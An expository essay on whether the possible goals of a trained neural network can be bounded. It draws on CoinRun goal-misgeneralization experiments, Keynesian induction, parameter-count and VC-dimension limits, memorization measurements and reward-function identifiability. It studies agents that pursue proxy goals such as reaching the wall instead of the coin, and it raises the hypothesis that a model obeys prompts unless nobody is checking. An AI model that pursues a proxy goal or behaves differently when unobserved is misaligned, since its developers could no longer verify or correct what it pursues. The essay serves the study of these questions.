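# Can the possible goals of a trained neural network be counted or bounded?

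## What does it mean to bound a system's possible goals, and why would a bound help?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a text or the screen of a video game, combines it with the parameters through many steps of multiplication and addition, and produces an output, such as the next word or a button press. A training algorithm starts with random parameters, then repeatedly scores the network's outputs on a large set of examples and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but they don't set the parameters by hand. How the network handles inputs unlike its training examples is a separate matter, called generalisation.

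Some trained networks behave as though they were pursuing a goal. Their developers want to know whether that goal is the one they intended or another that happened to earn the same score. One way to find out is to list the goals the system could have and look for evidence against all of them except the intended one. A goal hypothesis is a claim about what a trained system is pursuing, specific enough to predict some of its behaviour. The goal space is the set of goal hypotheses that could be true of the system before anyone considers the evidence against them. Bounding the goal space means putting an upper limit on its size, using facts such as the number of parameters or the content of the training data.

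### The coin and the end of the level

A simple video game shows why such a limit might help. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game designed to measure how well game-playing networks cope with levels they weren't trained on. The character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any obstacle in between kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward. Reinforcement learning trains the network, here called an agent, by adjusting it so that its actions earn more reward.

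Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the same result. In training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned identical rewards on every level, so the training score did not show which goal an agent had learned.

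Telling them apart afterwards also takes some care. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only ever moves or jumps to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way, so the agent's score is little evidence of an interest in coins. In one level the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

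Langosco and colleagues found that agents fetched the moved coin far more often when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. An agent that fetches the moved coin is not heading for the right-hand end regardless of where the coin is. This would show that it is pursuing the coin only if the coin and the right-hand end were the only possible goals. But collecting the coin also ends the level, so an agent whose goal was to finish each level quickly without dying would also fetch the coin, wherever it lay.

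A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the omitted candidates. Let I be the prior probability of the intended goal, meaning its probability before the evidence at hand, and let O be the total prior probability of every goal missing from the list. Suppose the evidence excludes all the listed rivals and is equally likely under everything that remains. The intended goal then has probability

I / (I + O).

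Suppose the intended goal has probability 0.30, the listed rivals together have 0.65, and the omitted goals have 0.05. Excluding the listed rivals raises the intended goal's probability to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. If the listed rivals had only 0.10 and the omitted goals 0.60, excluding the listed rivals would raise it only to 0.30/0.90, or about 33%. Once all the listed rivals are excluded, however many there were, the result depends only on how probable the intended goal is relative to the omitted ones. Elimination therefore needs either a complete list or good reason to think the omitted goals are improbable.

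Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to examine unrewarded test levels, and it produced only two candidate rules for the reward, one for collecting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures, which supplies one bit of information (a bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities). With that bit, the retrained agent collected 71.70% of the coins. But one bit was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possible rules to two, and most of the exclusion happened in that step.

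### Elimination as a form of inference

On the simplest account of evidence, a theory gains support when it predicts what people observe. Norton (1994), in *Science and Certainty*, points out that one can usually alter a theory without changing its observable consequences, and the altered theory then has exactly the same support. Similarly, a perfect record on the CoinRun training levels equally supports the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. Norton argues that scientists do sometimes reach near certainty on good evidence, and that elimination, which rules out competing theories, and a closely related method, demonstrative induction, explain how.

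Norton's example of demonstrative induction uses ravens. Seeing a few black ravens doesn't prove that all ravens are black, but it does if we add the premise that ravens are biologically such that they must all share one colour. That premise needs support of its own, which Norton says will usually be inductive. With goals, the corresponding premise is that the system's goal is one of those on the list. The physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that anyone was entitled to such a premise even in physics. He questioned whether two hypotheses could ever be the only ones imaginable. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces the modern worry about hypotheses nobody has thought of back to that question.

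Elimination also has critics as a general theory of evidence. Vineberg finds philosopher Philip Kitcher's version unsatisfactory and defends the Bayesian view that evidence confirms a hypothesis whenever it makes the hypothesis more probable. But she accepts that Bayesians must adopt parts of the eliminative approach. The formula above is one way to combine the two, and it leaves the probability of the omitted goals as the remaining concern.

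### Keynes and limited independent variety

The classic argument that induction needs a bounded set of alternatives comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he asked what the world would have to be like for repeated observation to make a generalisation probable. More instances can raise a generalisation's probability only if it starts above zero. He thought any argument for a starting value above zero must rest on "a finite number of exhaustive alternatives".

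In Keynes's model of how nature might supply them, an object has almost innumerable visible properties, which all arise from a smaller number of underlying generator properties. Some come from one generator alone, others from several in combination. If the number of generators is finite, so is the number of combinations (ten generators allow at most 1,023). Two visible properties that occur together then have a nonzero chance of belonging to the same group, and further instances can push that chance towards certainty. Keynes called the underlying constituents of a system, together with the laws connecting them, its independent variety. He assumed that this variety is limited, although the number of objects, or of facts about them, may be arbitrarily large.

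The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* describes what goes wrong without the assumption. Suppose property A has always come with property B, but any of an unlimited variety of other properties might come with A next time. As the number of possibilities grows towards infinity, we cannot begin to say how likely B is.

Keynes saw a further difficulty, that a visible property may have more than one possible cause. This fits the CoinRun agent closely, since its reaching the coin at the right-hand end might come from a cause that also makes it fetch a moved coin, or from one that does not. Limited variety keeps the number of such causes finite, and Keynes held that this is enough for claims of the form "the next instance will probably be like this". Claims about every instance also need some probability that only one cause is at work, and he knew of no ground for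 it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a goal, since "this system pursues what we intended" is normally meant to cover all the situations the system may enter, including ones quite unlike the tests.

Keynes relaxed his assumption by requiring only a prior probability above zero that variety is limited, rather than certainty. The uniformity of past experience can then raise that probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this argument is either circular or needs a more basic assumption to support the prior, and so on without end. Keynes conceded that he had no perfectly adequate reason to offer.

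A neural network looks easier to bound than nature at large, because people built it and know its size. For example, a network with one trillion parameters of 16 bits each fills about two terabytes. Those parameters and the program that runs them are all there is inside the network to account for whatever it is pursuing. Keynes had to assume that his generators were limited, but here the file size gives the limit. That limit applies to the material from which a goal might arise, and how it carries over to goals depends on what counts as a goal.

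### Three things a goal may be

One can define a goal as a pattern in the network's function, which is its complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. In this sense, "moves right" describes what the CoinRun agent does across levels. Two networks with the same function then have the same goals, however different they are inside. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, dislike behavioural definitions of this kind because intelligence would then involve little more than executing the behaviour that defines the goal. Also, if the goal is just the whole of the behaviour, one has to know all the behaviour to state the goal, so the goal predicts nothing new.

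A goal may instead be a reward function that would explain the behaviour: a rule assigning a number to each state or outcome, such that a system trying to collect high numbers would act as this one does. Langosco and colleagues write the inference as

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R),

where τ is a record of the agent's behaviour, R is a candidate reward function and η(R) is its prior. In words, a reward function becomes more credible the better it predicts what the agent did, starting from however credible it was before.

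Counting reward functions overcounts goals, because different reward functions can express the same goal. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents a reward of 10 for getting the coin and Armstrong and colleagues gave 1, but the goal was the same. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) that obey five axioms correspond to a reward function that is unique up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward therefore leaves the preferences unchanged, and a count that treats each rescaled copy as a new goal will be infinite even for a single set of preferences. One of the axioms also requires that any two options be either ranked or judged equally good, so no reward function can express a goal that treats justice and mercy as incomparable.

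The third possibility is an objective represented inside the network that the network uses to choose what to do. Behaviour is then only indirect evidence of the goal. The CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues show how far behaviour and an internal quantity can diverge. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest for positions against the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. So the actor's behaviour fits "move right", the critic's estimates fit "get to the wall", and neither fits "get the coin". But the actor does not use the critic as an objective during play, and Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate an internal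 optimisation process with its own objective. Their agent may well have a goal in the behavioural sense but not in this stricter one.

The number of possible goals depends on how a goal is defined. If each function the network can compute counts as having one goal, there are at most as many goals as functions. If a goal is a reward function, there are infinitely many until we decide which ones to treat as the same. If a goal is an objective represented inside the network, it has to fit in the parameters alongside everything else the network stores, and there may be comparatively few.

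### Finite, measurable, tightly bounded, eliminable

"The possible goals are bounded" can also mean several things, some much stronger than others. The table lists four properties a set may have, each with an example of a set that has it but lacks the property in the next row.

| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | The list has an end | Book covers sorted into "red" and "not red": two entries, with no agreed probability for either |
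| Measurable | One can assign a probability to each part of the set, and has a reason for the assignment | PINs of people who all use their year of birth: birth records supply the probabilities, but the obvious limit of 10,000 is about a hundred times too high |
| Tightly bounded | The known upper limit is close to the true size | Secret keys of 128 binary digits: exactly 2^128 of them, and nobody could try them all |
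| Small enough to eliminate | The available tests can exclude every rival | "Coin" and "end of the level", if those are the only candidates: a few levels with the coin moved will separate them |

Measurability is the least clear of the four. Mathematically, every finite set is measurable, because one can always give each of its n members the probability 1/n, but there may be no reason to do so. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, sets out the conditions under which Keynes allowed equal probabilities. Among them, the alternatives must exclude one another, the evidence must favour none of them, and none may split further into alternatives of the same kind. "Not red" fails the last condition because it splits into blue, green and the other colours. "Something other than the coin" fails in the same way, and a developer who gives it a probability of one half has no better basis than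 someone who gives one half to "not red" when guessing the colour of the book cover.

Continuous quantities cause a related problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a liquid. If we know only that the liquid's volume per unit of mass is between 1 and 3, spreading probability evenly over that range makes the volume equally likely to be above or below 2. But the liquid's density is then between 1/3 and 1, and spreading probability evenly over that range makes the density equally likely to be above or below 2/3, which corresponds to a volume of 1.5. The probabilities therefore depend on how the quantity is described, and goals can also be described in many ways.

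An infinite set, on the other hand, can be measurable. Its members cannot all have the same probability, because equal shares add up to either zero or infinity, but unequal shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one. This loosens Keynes's requirement considerably, because elimination can proceed over an infinite list as long as a few members have nearly all the probability and somebody can justify assigning it to them.

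Langosco and colleagues studied an agent that can move up, down, left or right in a small grid. Each accessible square has one candidate reward function, which gives 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere. They compared how well two explanations predicted the agent's path, that it was pursuing one of those squares or that it was following a fixed policy with no goal. The calculated probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 when it reliably headed for where the target had been in training, and 0.0674 when it had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. They concede that the method has little practical use because nobody knows how to choose a sensible prior over goals for most tasks, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out in large or complex environments.

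## Does a finite number of parameters make the number of possible goals finite?

A network's size puts the simplest limit on what it can do. Suppose a network has W parameters and each can take V different values. There are V choices for the first parameter, V for the second and so on, which makes V^W possible settings. For a given program to run them, each setting computes exactly one function, so the network can compute at most V^W functions. For a network with one trillion parameters of 16 bits each, V is 2^16 (65,536 values) and W is 10^12, so

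V^W = (2^16)^(10^12) = 2^(1.6 × 10^13).

This number has about 4.8 trillion decimal digits. In *Neuronal Capacity*, Baldi and Vershynin (2018) define the capacity of a learning machine as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. By that definition, the network's capacity is at most 1.6 × 10^13 bits, the size of its file.

The limit excludes almost all conceivable functions. A function that answers yes or no to every n-bit input gives 2^n answers, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. At n = 44, or about five and a half characters of plain text, 2^n is about 1.76 × 10^13, and there are more functions than possible parameter settings. But nearly all of the excluded functions are patternless lists of answers that nobody would suspect a trained system of following. A rival goal written on one page takes about 24,000 bits, and the file has room for more than 600 million such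 pages.

### Real-valued parameters

The count is finite because each parameter can take only finitely many values. Theorists often let parameters be any real number instead, and then even a network that just multiplies its input by a single parameter w can compute infinitely many functions, one for each w. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, that solves a problem no ordinary computer program can solve. The transformer relies on a number that no file could hold, whose infinitely many digits encode which programs eventually stop running.

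Even with real parameters, a network can compute only finitely many functions if it has finitely many possible inputs and outputs. Baldi and Vershynin's results for a single neuron show how much real parameters can increase that number. The neuron takes 1,000 two-valued inputs, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and outputs yes if the total is positive. If the constant and all the weights must be +1 or −1, there are 2^1,001 settings, each computing a different function. If they can be any real numbers, the number of functions is between 2^499,500 and 2^1,000,000. Infinite precision therefore raises the neuron's capacity from about a thousand bits to at most a million.

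### Interchangeable neurons

V^W overcounts when different settings compute the same function. The simplest cause is that neurons in the same hidden layer (a layer between input and output) are interchangeable. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the output. A hidden layer of U neurons has U! = U × (U − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, so Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, divide V^W by the number of orders of each hidden layer.

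They checked the formula by enumerating very small networks. One of these has a single hidden layer of four neurons and 12 weights, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 settings. Each hidden neuron has three weights, which gives eight possible kinds of neuron. Since order doesn't matter, a network is a choice of four neurons from these eight kinds, with repeats allowed. There are 330 such choices, and each gives a different formula when written out in symbols.

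The formula gives 4,096/24, or about 171, which is fewer than the 330 symbolically different networks that exist. Dividing by 24 assumes that every setting has 24 distinct rearrangements, but a network with identical neurons has fewer, and one with four identical neurons has only one. Szymanski and colleagues derive the formula by keeping only the largest term of a sum, so it gives an estimate, and the only strict ceiling here is V^W. The estimate improves as V grows, because identical neurons become rarer. With three possible values per weight, the formula gives about 22,000, and the actual number is 27,405.

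Szymanski and colleagues compared the networks' outputs at 1,001 points between −1 and 1. With ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted input is negative, the 330 single-layer networks computed only 41 different functions. This means 99% of the possible weight settings are redundant. With two other common types of neuron, the numbers of different functions were 25 and 125. Arranging the same 12 weights in two hidden layers of two neurons gave 147 different ReLU functions.

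Symmetry doesn't give a similar reduction in a large network. Suppose the trillion-parameter network has 100 layers of 50,000 interchangeable neurons. The neurons in each layer can be ordered in 50,000! ways, which takes about 708,000 bits to index, so ignoring order in all 100 layers saves about 7 × 10^7 bits. That reduces the exponent from 1.6 × 10^13 to about 1.59999 × 10^13. ReLU neurons have another symmetry, since doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged. Only about 8 bits of a 16-bit number record its scale, so accounting for this symmetry saves at most about another 4 × 10^7 bits.

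The saving is small because each neuron now has about 200,000 parameters of its own, or 3.2 million bits, while its place in the order accounts for only about 14 bits. A large reduction would have to come from something else, such as trained networks having much shorter descriptions than their files.

### Behaviour on a limited number of inputs

Developers observe a network's function on only some number m of inputs, so it is also useful to count how many patterns of behaviour the network could show on those inputs. If they run a CoinRun agent on m levels and record only whether it collects the coin in each, there are 2^m possible records. The growth function gives, for each m, the largest number of different records that a class of networks can produce on any m inputs. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest m for which the class can produce all 2^m records on some set of m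 inputs.

On such a set of inputs, the results on all but one give no information about the last, because the class contains networks that match all the earlier results and differ on that one. The limit on network size is guaranteed to rule out some records only when m exceeds the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is d, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of records to (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. With d = 10 and m = 100, for example, the class can produce at most about 2 × 10^14 of the 10^30 conceivable records.

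Producing 2^m records takes at least 2^m functions, so the VC dimension can never exceed the capacity, as Baldi and Vershynin note. For the trillion-parameter network it is therefore at most 1.6 × 10^13. Learning theorists have also found limits that hold for real-valued parameters, where counting settings is no help. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, consider transformers with L layers and W parameters that read T tokens, the words and word fragments into which a language model divides text. They simplify attention, the step that gathers information from other positions in the text, so that it uses only the positions with the highest scores. They prove that the VC dimension grows no faster than

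L × W × log(T × W)

and that some transformers nearly reach this rate. Once one fixes which positions win each comparison and which ReLU neurons are active, the output is a polynomial in the parameters, and there is a limit on how many patterns of positive and negative values a set of polynomials can take.

With 100 layers, 10^12 parameters and a million tokens, the expression comes to about 6 × 10^15, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring an unspecified constant factor. That is several hundred times the size of the 16-bit file, so the plain count of settings is probably the better limit here. Dooley and colleagues study the smoother form of attention that language models normally use, and find that for a transformer of fixed size reading n tokens, the VC dimension grows no faster than n^4. They can also construct transformers for which it grows in proportion to n, so the true growth rate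 could be anywhere between the two.

A language model can also write a chain of thought, intermediate text that it reads back before answering. Yang and colleagues find that this makes little difference to how many examples a transformer needs to learn, provided the training data include the whole chain of thought. The chain's length appears in the expression above only inside the logarithm, so adding a million tokens of chain of thought to a million tokens of input raises the expression by less than 2%.

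### How much trained networks store

All of these are limits on what some setting of the parameters could do, but training might reach only a small part of that range. One way to test this is to train networks on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and measure how much they memorise.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Encoding a sequence takes 704 bits using a network that has learned nothing about it, and fewer using one that has memorised part of it, so the difference measures how much the network has stored. The total amount stored rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers. With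 32-bit numbers the average was 3.83, so doubling the bits used for each parameter increased the amount stored by only 9%. Morris and colleagues point out that training may not find the best parameter setting, so their measurements are lower bounds on what the networks can store.

Newer measurements vary by a factor of about eight. Tan, Du and Feng repeated the experiment on a network with 2.2 million parameters and measured 3.95 bits (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, 2026). Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues had networks memorise random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and measured a little over 2 bits (*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, 2026). Two papers report estimates below 1 bit: *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which used random labels, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy,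 2026), which used random strings of 100 binary digits.

| Measurement | What the networks memorised | Bits per parameter | Total for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 × 10^12 bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 | 0.8 × 10^12 bits |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 | 2.0 to 2.2 × 10^12 bits |
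| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens, 16-bit training | 3.51 | 3.5 × 10^12 bits |
| Tan and colleagues | Random tokens | 3.95 | 4.0 × 10^12 bits |

Part of the spread probably comes from how long training lasted. Tan and colleagues' network stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The figure also depends on which parameters one counts. In Basareh and colleagues' largest experiment, 99% of the parameters were in the table that turns each word into numbers. Leaving that table out would give about 150 bits per parameter, which is more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold.

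Storage measurements give a lower limit on the number of functions. To store k bits about arbitrary data, a network must be able to end up in roughly 2^k distinguishable states, since otherwise it could not record which data it was trained on. If the measured capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter holds at a trillion parameters, training could reach at least about 2^(3.5 × 10^12) functions. The simple count, V^W, gives a ceiling of 2^(1.6 × 10^13), so the two exponents differ by less than a factor of five. This is a long extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured capacity on networks of at most 20 million parameters. Still, it suggests that V^W is a fairly good estimate of the number of functions, at least on a logarithmic scale, and that any large reduction will have to come from counting goals rather than functions.

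The training signal can impose a much lower limit when it carries little information. Reinforcement learning often marks each answer only as right or wrong, which supplies at most about one bit per answer. If the starting network, the questions and the random numbers used in training are all fixed, a run of one million answers can end in at most 2^1,000,000 different networks, however large they are. Tan and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters on data in which they had planted secret numbers. Supervised training, which shows the network the correct answers, stored 92% of the information in the two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the network rarely guessed a secret and so was rarely rewarded for one. This limit applies only to what reinforcement learning changes. A goal the network already had from earlier training could survive the run, and the count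 would not include it.

### From functions to goals

If two CoinRun agents both go for the coin but jump at different moments, they have different functions and the same goal. Many parameter settings also produce only noise and have no real goal. So there could be far fewer goals than functions. But if a goal is a reward function, a single network's behaviour may fit infinitely many reward functions.

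If an agent chooses once among three end states, A, B and C, each with a reward between 0 and 1, then its reward function is a list of three numbers, such as (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). There are infinitely many such lists. Leaving ties aside, there are only three possible best choices, and by symmetry each is best for exactly a third of the space of reward functions. An agent with rewards (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) and one with (0.51, 0.50, 0.49) both choose A, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by their choices. If each reward is limited to 16 bits, the number of reward functions falls to 2^48, or about 280 trillion, but there are still three possible best choices.

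The number of distinguishable goals depends on which choices the agent may face. If A is sometimes unavailable, it matters whether the agent prefers B to C, and there are six possible rankings instead of three best choices. If the agent may also face gambles, the distances between the rewards matter. An agent with rewards (1, 0.6, 0) prefers B to an even chance of A or C, while one with (1, 0.4, 0) prefers the gamble. For any two different values of the middle reward, some gamble separates them, so if the agent may face every possible gamble, there are infinitely many goals again. However, a 16-bit network could not display all of them, because its parameters can encode only finitely many functions.

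Longer tasks work the same way. On a grid of ten squares with four moves available on each, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 plans that assign one move to every square. For every reward function on this grid, at least one of these plans is optimal. If we group the infinitely many reward functions by the complete set of best moves on each square, including ties, there are at most 15^10 groups, or about 577 billion.

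### Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour alone

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms that do this from an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Even unlimited data from an optimal policy cannot single out one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which reward functions remain consistent with the data.

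Besides rescaling every reward, one change that makes no difference is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The discount rate γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at a flag halfway through a level and 0 everywhere else. Reaching the flag adds 9 to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which is worth 9 when discounted to the time of arrival, so the two cancel. If the agent stays at the flag forever, it loses 1 per step, which also adds up to a discounted 9. The same behaviour is therefore optimal as before, even though the new reward function appears to reward reaching the flag.

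When an action's outcome depends on chance, only the average reward matters. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. The action is worth 1 on average whether the rewards are 1 for each outcome, 2 for heads and 0 for tails, or 0 for heads and 2 for tails.

Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for R₂ to have the same optimal policies as R₁. There must be a number Ψ(s) for every state such that, for every state and action,

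E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were best under R₁. E stands for the average over what may happen next, and Ψ(s) turns out to be the most an agent can expect to collect from s onwards. In other words, the best actions have to remain equally good, while every other action may be worse by any amount. In the example with three end states, any change that keeps A on top satisfies this.

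All this holds for one environment, and in a new environment, reward functions that were equivalent before can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the agent can choose between the toss and a certain reward of 1.2. With a fair coin, it refuses the toss under all three sets of rewards. If the coin instead lands heads nine times out of ten, the toss is worth 1, 1.8 or 0.2 on average under the three sets, and the agent accepts it only under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on how an action turns out. Wherever the chances of the outcomes have changed, a reward function equivalent to the true one in the old environment can give the actions any average rewards in the new one. Optimal behaviour in training therefore cannot guarantee that the agent has the intended reward function in deployment, even with unlimited training data.

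### When the number of goals is finite

If goals differ only when behaviour differs, the trillion-parameter network has at most 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible goals, one for each function.

If a goal is an objective encoded in the parameters, two networks might behave identically and still encode different goals. The number of possible goals is still at most the number of possible parameter settings. An objective that occupied only 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each would have at most 2^16,000 versions.

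The number of parameters doesn't limit the number of possible goals if every distinct reward function counts as a separate goal. It also sets no limit if a goal depends on something outside the network, because the size of the network's file limits how many encodings are possible but not what they might refer to. For example, the same network could play two games in which identical pictures stand for different objects. If its goal is defined by the actual objects, it has a different goal in each game.

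### Goals that arrive while the network is running

A language model's goal doesn't have to be stored in its parameters. A user can tell it to collect the coin in one session and to reach the wall in the next, with the same parameters in both. It might also pick up a goal from notes it wrote earlier or a web page it opened. This looks like a serious objection to any limit based on file size.

The objection barely affects the count in the case of prompts. A prompt is part of the input, and a network's function already specifies its output for every possible input, so the number of functions stays the same. However, one function can include many goals, one for each instruction that the network would follow.

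The number of prompts is also limited. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token carries 17 bits, so a prompt of one million tokens carries 1.7 × 10^7 bits, about a millionth of what the parameters hold. Dooley and colleagues study a similar question by holding the trained parameters fixed and treating part of the input as adjustable. Their general theorem limits the resulting VC dimension to the order of n^6 for inputs of n tokens. But they point out that when the tokens come from a finite vocabulary, counting the possible inputs gives a much lower limit, n times the number of bits per token.

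Some evidence suggests that inputs store information less efficiently than parameters. Tan and colleagues compared adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a frozen network, with prompt tuning, which trains only a list of numbers placed in front of the input. With about 37,000 trainable numbers in each case, a good adapter stored about 3 bits per number, while the tuned prompt stored 0.19, or about 7,000 bits in total. That is still more than enough for a goal, since an instruction of ten tokens takes only 170 bits at 17 bits per token.

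Memory and tools make the number of possible goals harder to bound. A system that can keep 100 terabytes of notes can store 8 × 10^14 bits, 50 times as many as the network's file contains. Two systems with identical parameters and different notes may pursue different goals for years. The network still computes the same function of whatever notes it is given, but the goal of the whole system depends on everything it has stored and on the programs it can call. If storage is unlimited, so is the number of possible goals. Over a finite working life the number is still finite, because the system can read only a finite amount. At 17 bits per token, it would need to read a little under a trillion tokens to take in as many bits as its parameters contain.

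A developer in this position needs to know more than the system's current goal. "It does what the prompt asks" is itself a hypothesis about the goal, and the alternatives include "it does what the prompt asks unless nobody is checking". These alternatives are different functions, so V^W limits their number too, but there are still very many. With only two possible goals and 50 kinds of situation, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, ways to assign a goal to each kind of situation, and the trillion-parameter network has more than enough capacity to encode any one of them.

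## How much smaller does the set become if the network has a short description?

A file can be much larger than the information needed to recreate it. A program of a few lines can print the first trillion digits of π, even though the digits fill hundreds of gigabytes. If a trained network also has a short description, it belongs to a much smaller set than the 2^(1.6 × 10^13) possible settings of a trillion 16-bit parameters.

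The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, in a programming language fixed beforehand. For a function, the program must give the right output for every input. The number of programs with at most k bits, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1.

Each program computes at most one function, so fewer than 2^(k+1) functions have a complexity of k or less. By the same count, compressible networks are rare, since fewer than one in 500 of the possible 16-bit weight settings has a description ten or more bits shorter than the file.

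Suppose an engineer publishes a decompression program, trains a network, and then finds a k-bit file from which the program rebuilds that network. The network must then be one of fewer than 2^(k+1) things the program can produce from files of at most k bits. The order matters because an engineer who wrote the program after training could hide the whole network inside it and "rebuild" the network from a one-bit file. One remedy is to add the program's length to the file's length, as in the minimum description length method, which *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) dates to 1978. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) follows the same principle by adding the bits needed to record choices such as the learning rate.

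A k-bit file proves that K is at most about k, but there is no general way to certify that no shorter file exists. Suppose a program could certify how many bits any string needs. A second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one that needs more than a billion bits. If the two programs together take up a million bits, they are a million-bit description of a string that needs more than a billion, which is a contradiction. So someone may always find a better compressor, and we can't tell how close a given limit is to the true value.

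Kolmogorov complexity also gives a way to assign probabilities to infinitely many functions. The universal prior, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, gives each function f a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)). Each extra bit in a function's shortest program halves its probability, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. The values 2^(−K(f)) have a finite sum only if each program marks its own end. Lotfi and colleagues allow about 2 log₂ C extra bits for this in a file of C bits, which is 84 bits for a file of 4 × 10^12 bits. None of this shows whether training favours simple functions in this way.

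### Small weights and short programs

Developers usually keep a network's weights small during training, although they don't search for short programs. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which limits the weight norm, a measure of the weights' overall size. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one type of network, small weights correspond to short programs.

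The networks in question are looped transformers, which apply the same layers again and again. They also gain a blank position to write on at each step, so they can run any computer program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. To measure the size of the weights, raise the absolute value of each to a power p (2, for example), add up the results and divide by δ^p. A weight of size δ adds exactly 1 to this total. Musat shows that the smallest total with which any such network can compute a function f is approximately

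K(f) / log₂ K(f),

and that the ratio between the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n nonzero weights. Neurons with only zero weights do nothing, so we can delete them and keep at most roughly n neurons. The remaining weights fit in a grid with about n columns, so naming each weight's column takes about log₂ n bits. Recording the weights' values and the number of weights in each row takes only a few more bits per weight if the weights are small. Adding a simulator, which is the same for every network, gives a program of about n log₂ n bits. For a million nonzero weights, this is about 20 million bits plus the smaller terms.

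The other half of the proof turns a program of m bits into a network. Musat stores the program as a pattern of zeros and δs in a large, mostly empty square of weights. Each nonzero weight could go in so many places that its position can record nearly log₂ m bits. A small circuit keeps track of the current row and column and copies out the pattern one entry at a time. A fixed interpreter then decodes the program and runs it. The network needs about m / log₂ m nonzero weights, which matches the number from the first half.

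The match is only approximate at realistic sizes. With the square that Musat uses in the proof, storing a program of m = 2^20 bits (about a million) takes roughly 387,000 nonzero weights, while the formula m / log₂ m gives about 52,000. At 1.6 × 10^13 bits, the size of the trillion-parameter network's file, the construction still uses about twice as many nonzero weights as the formula gives.

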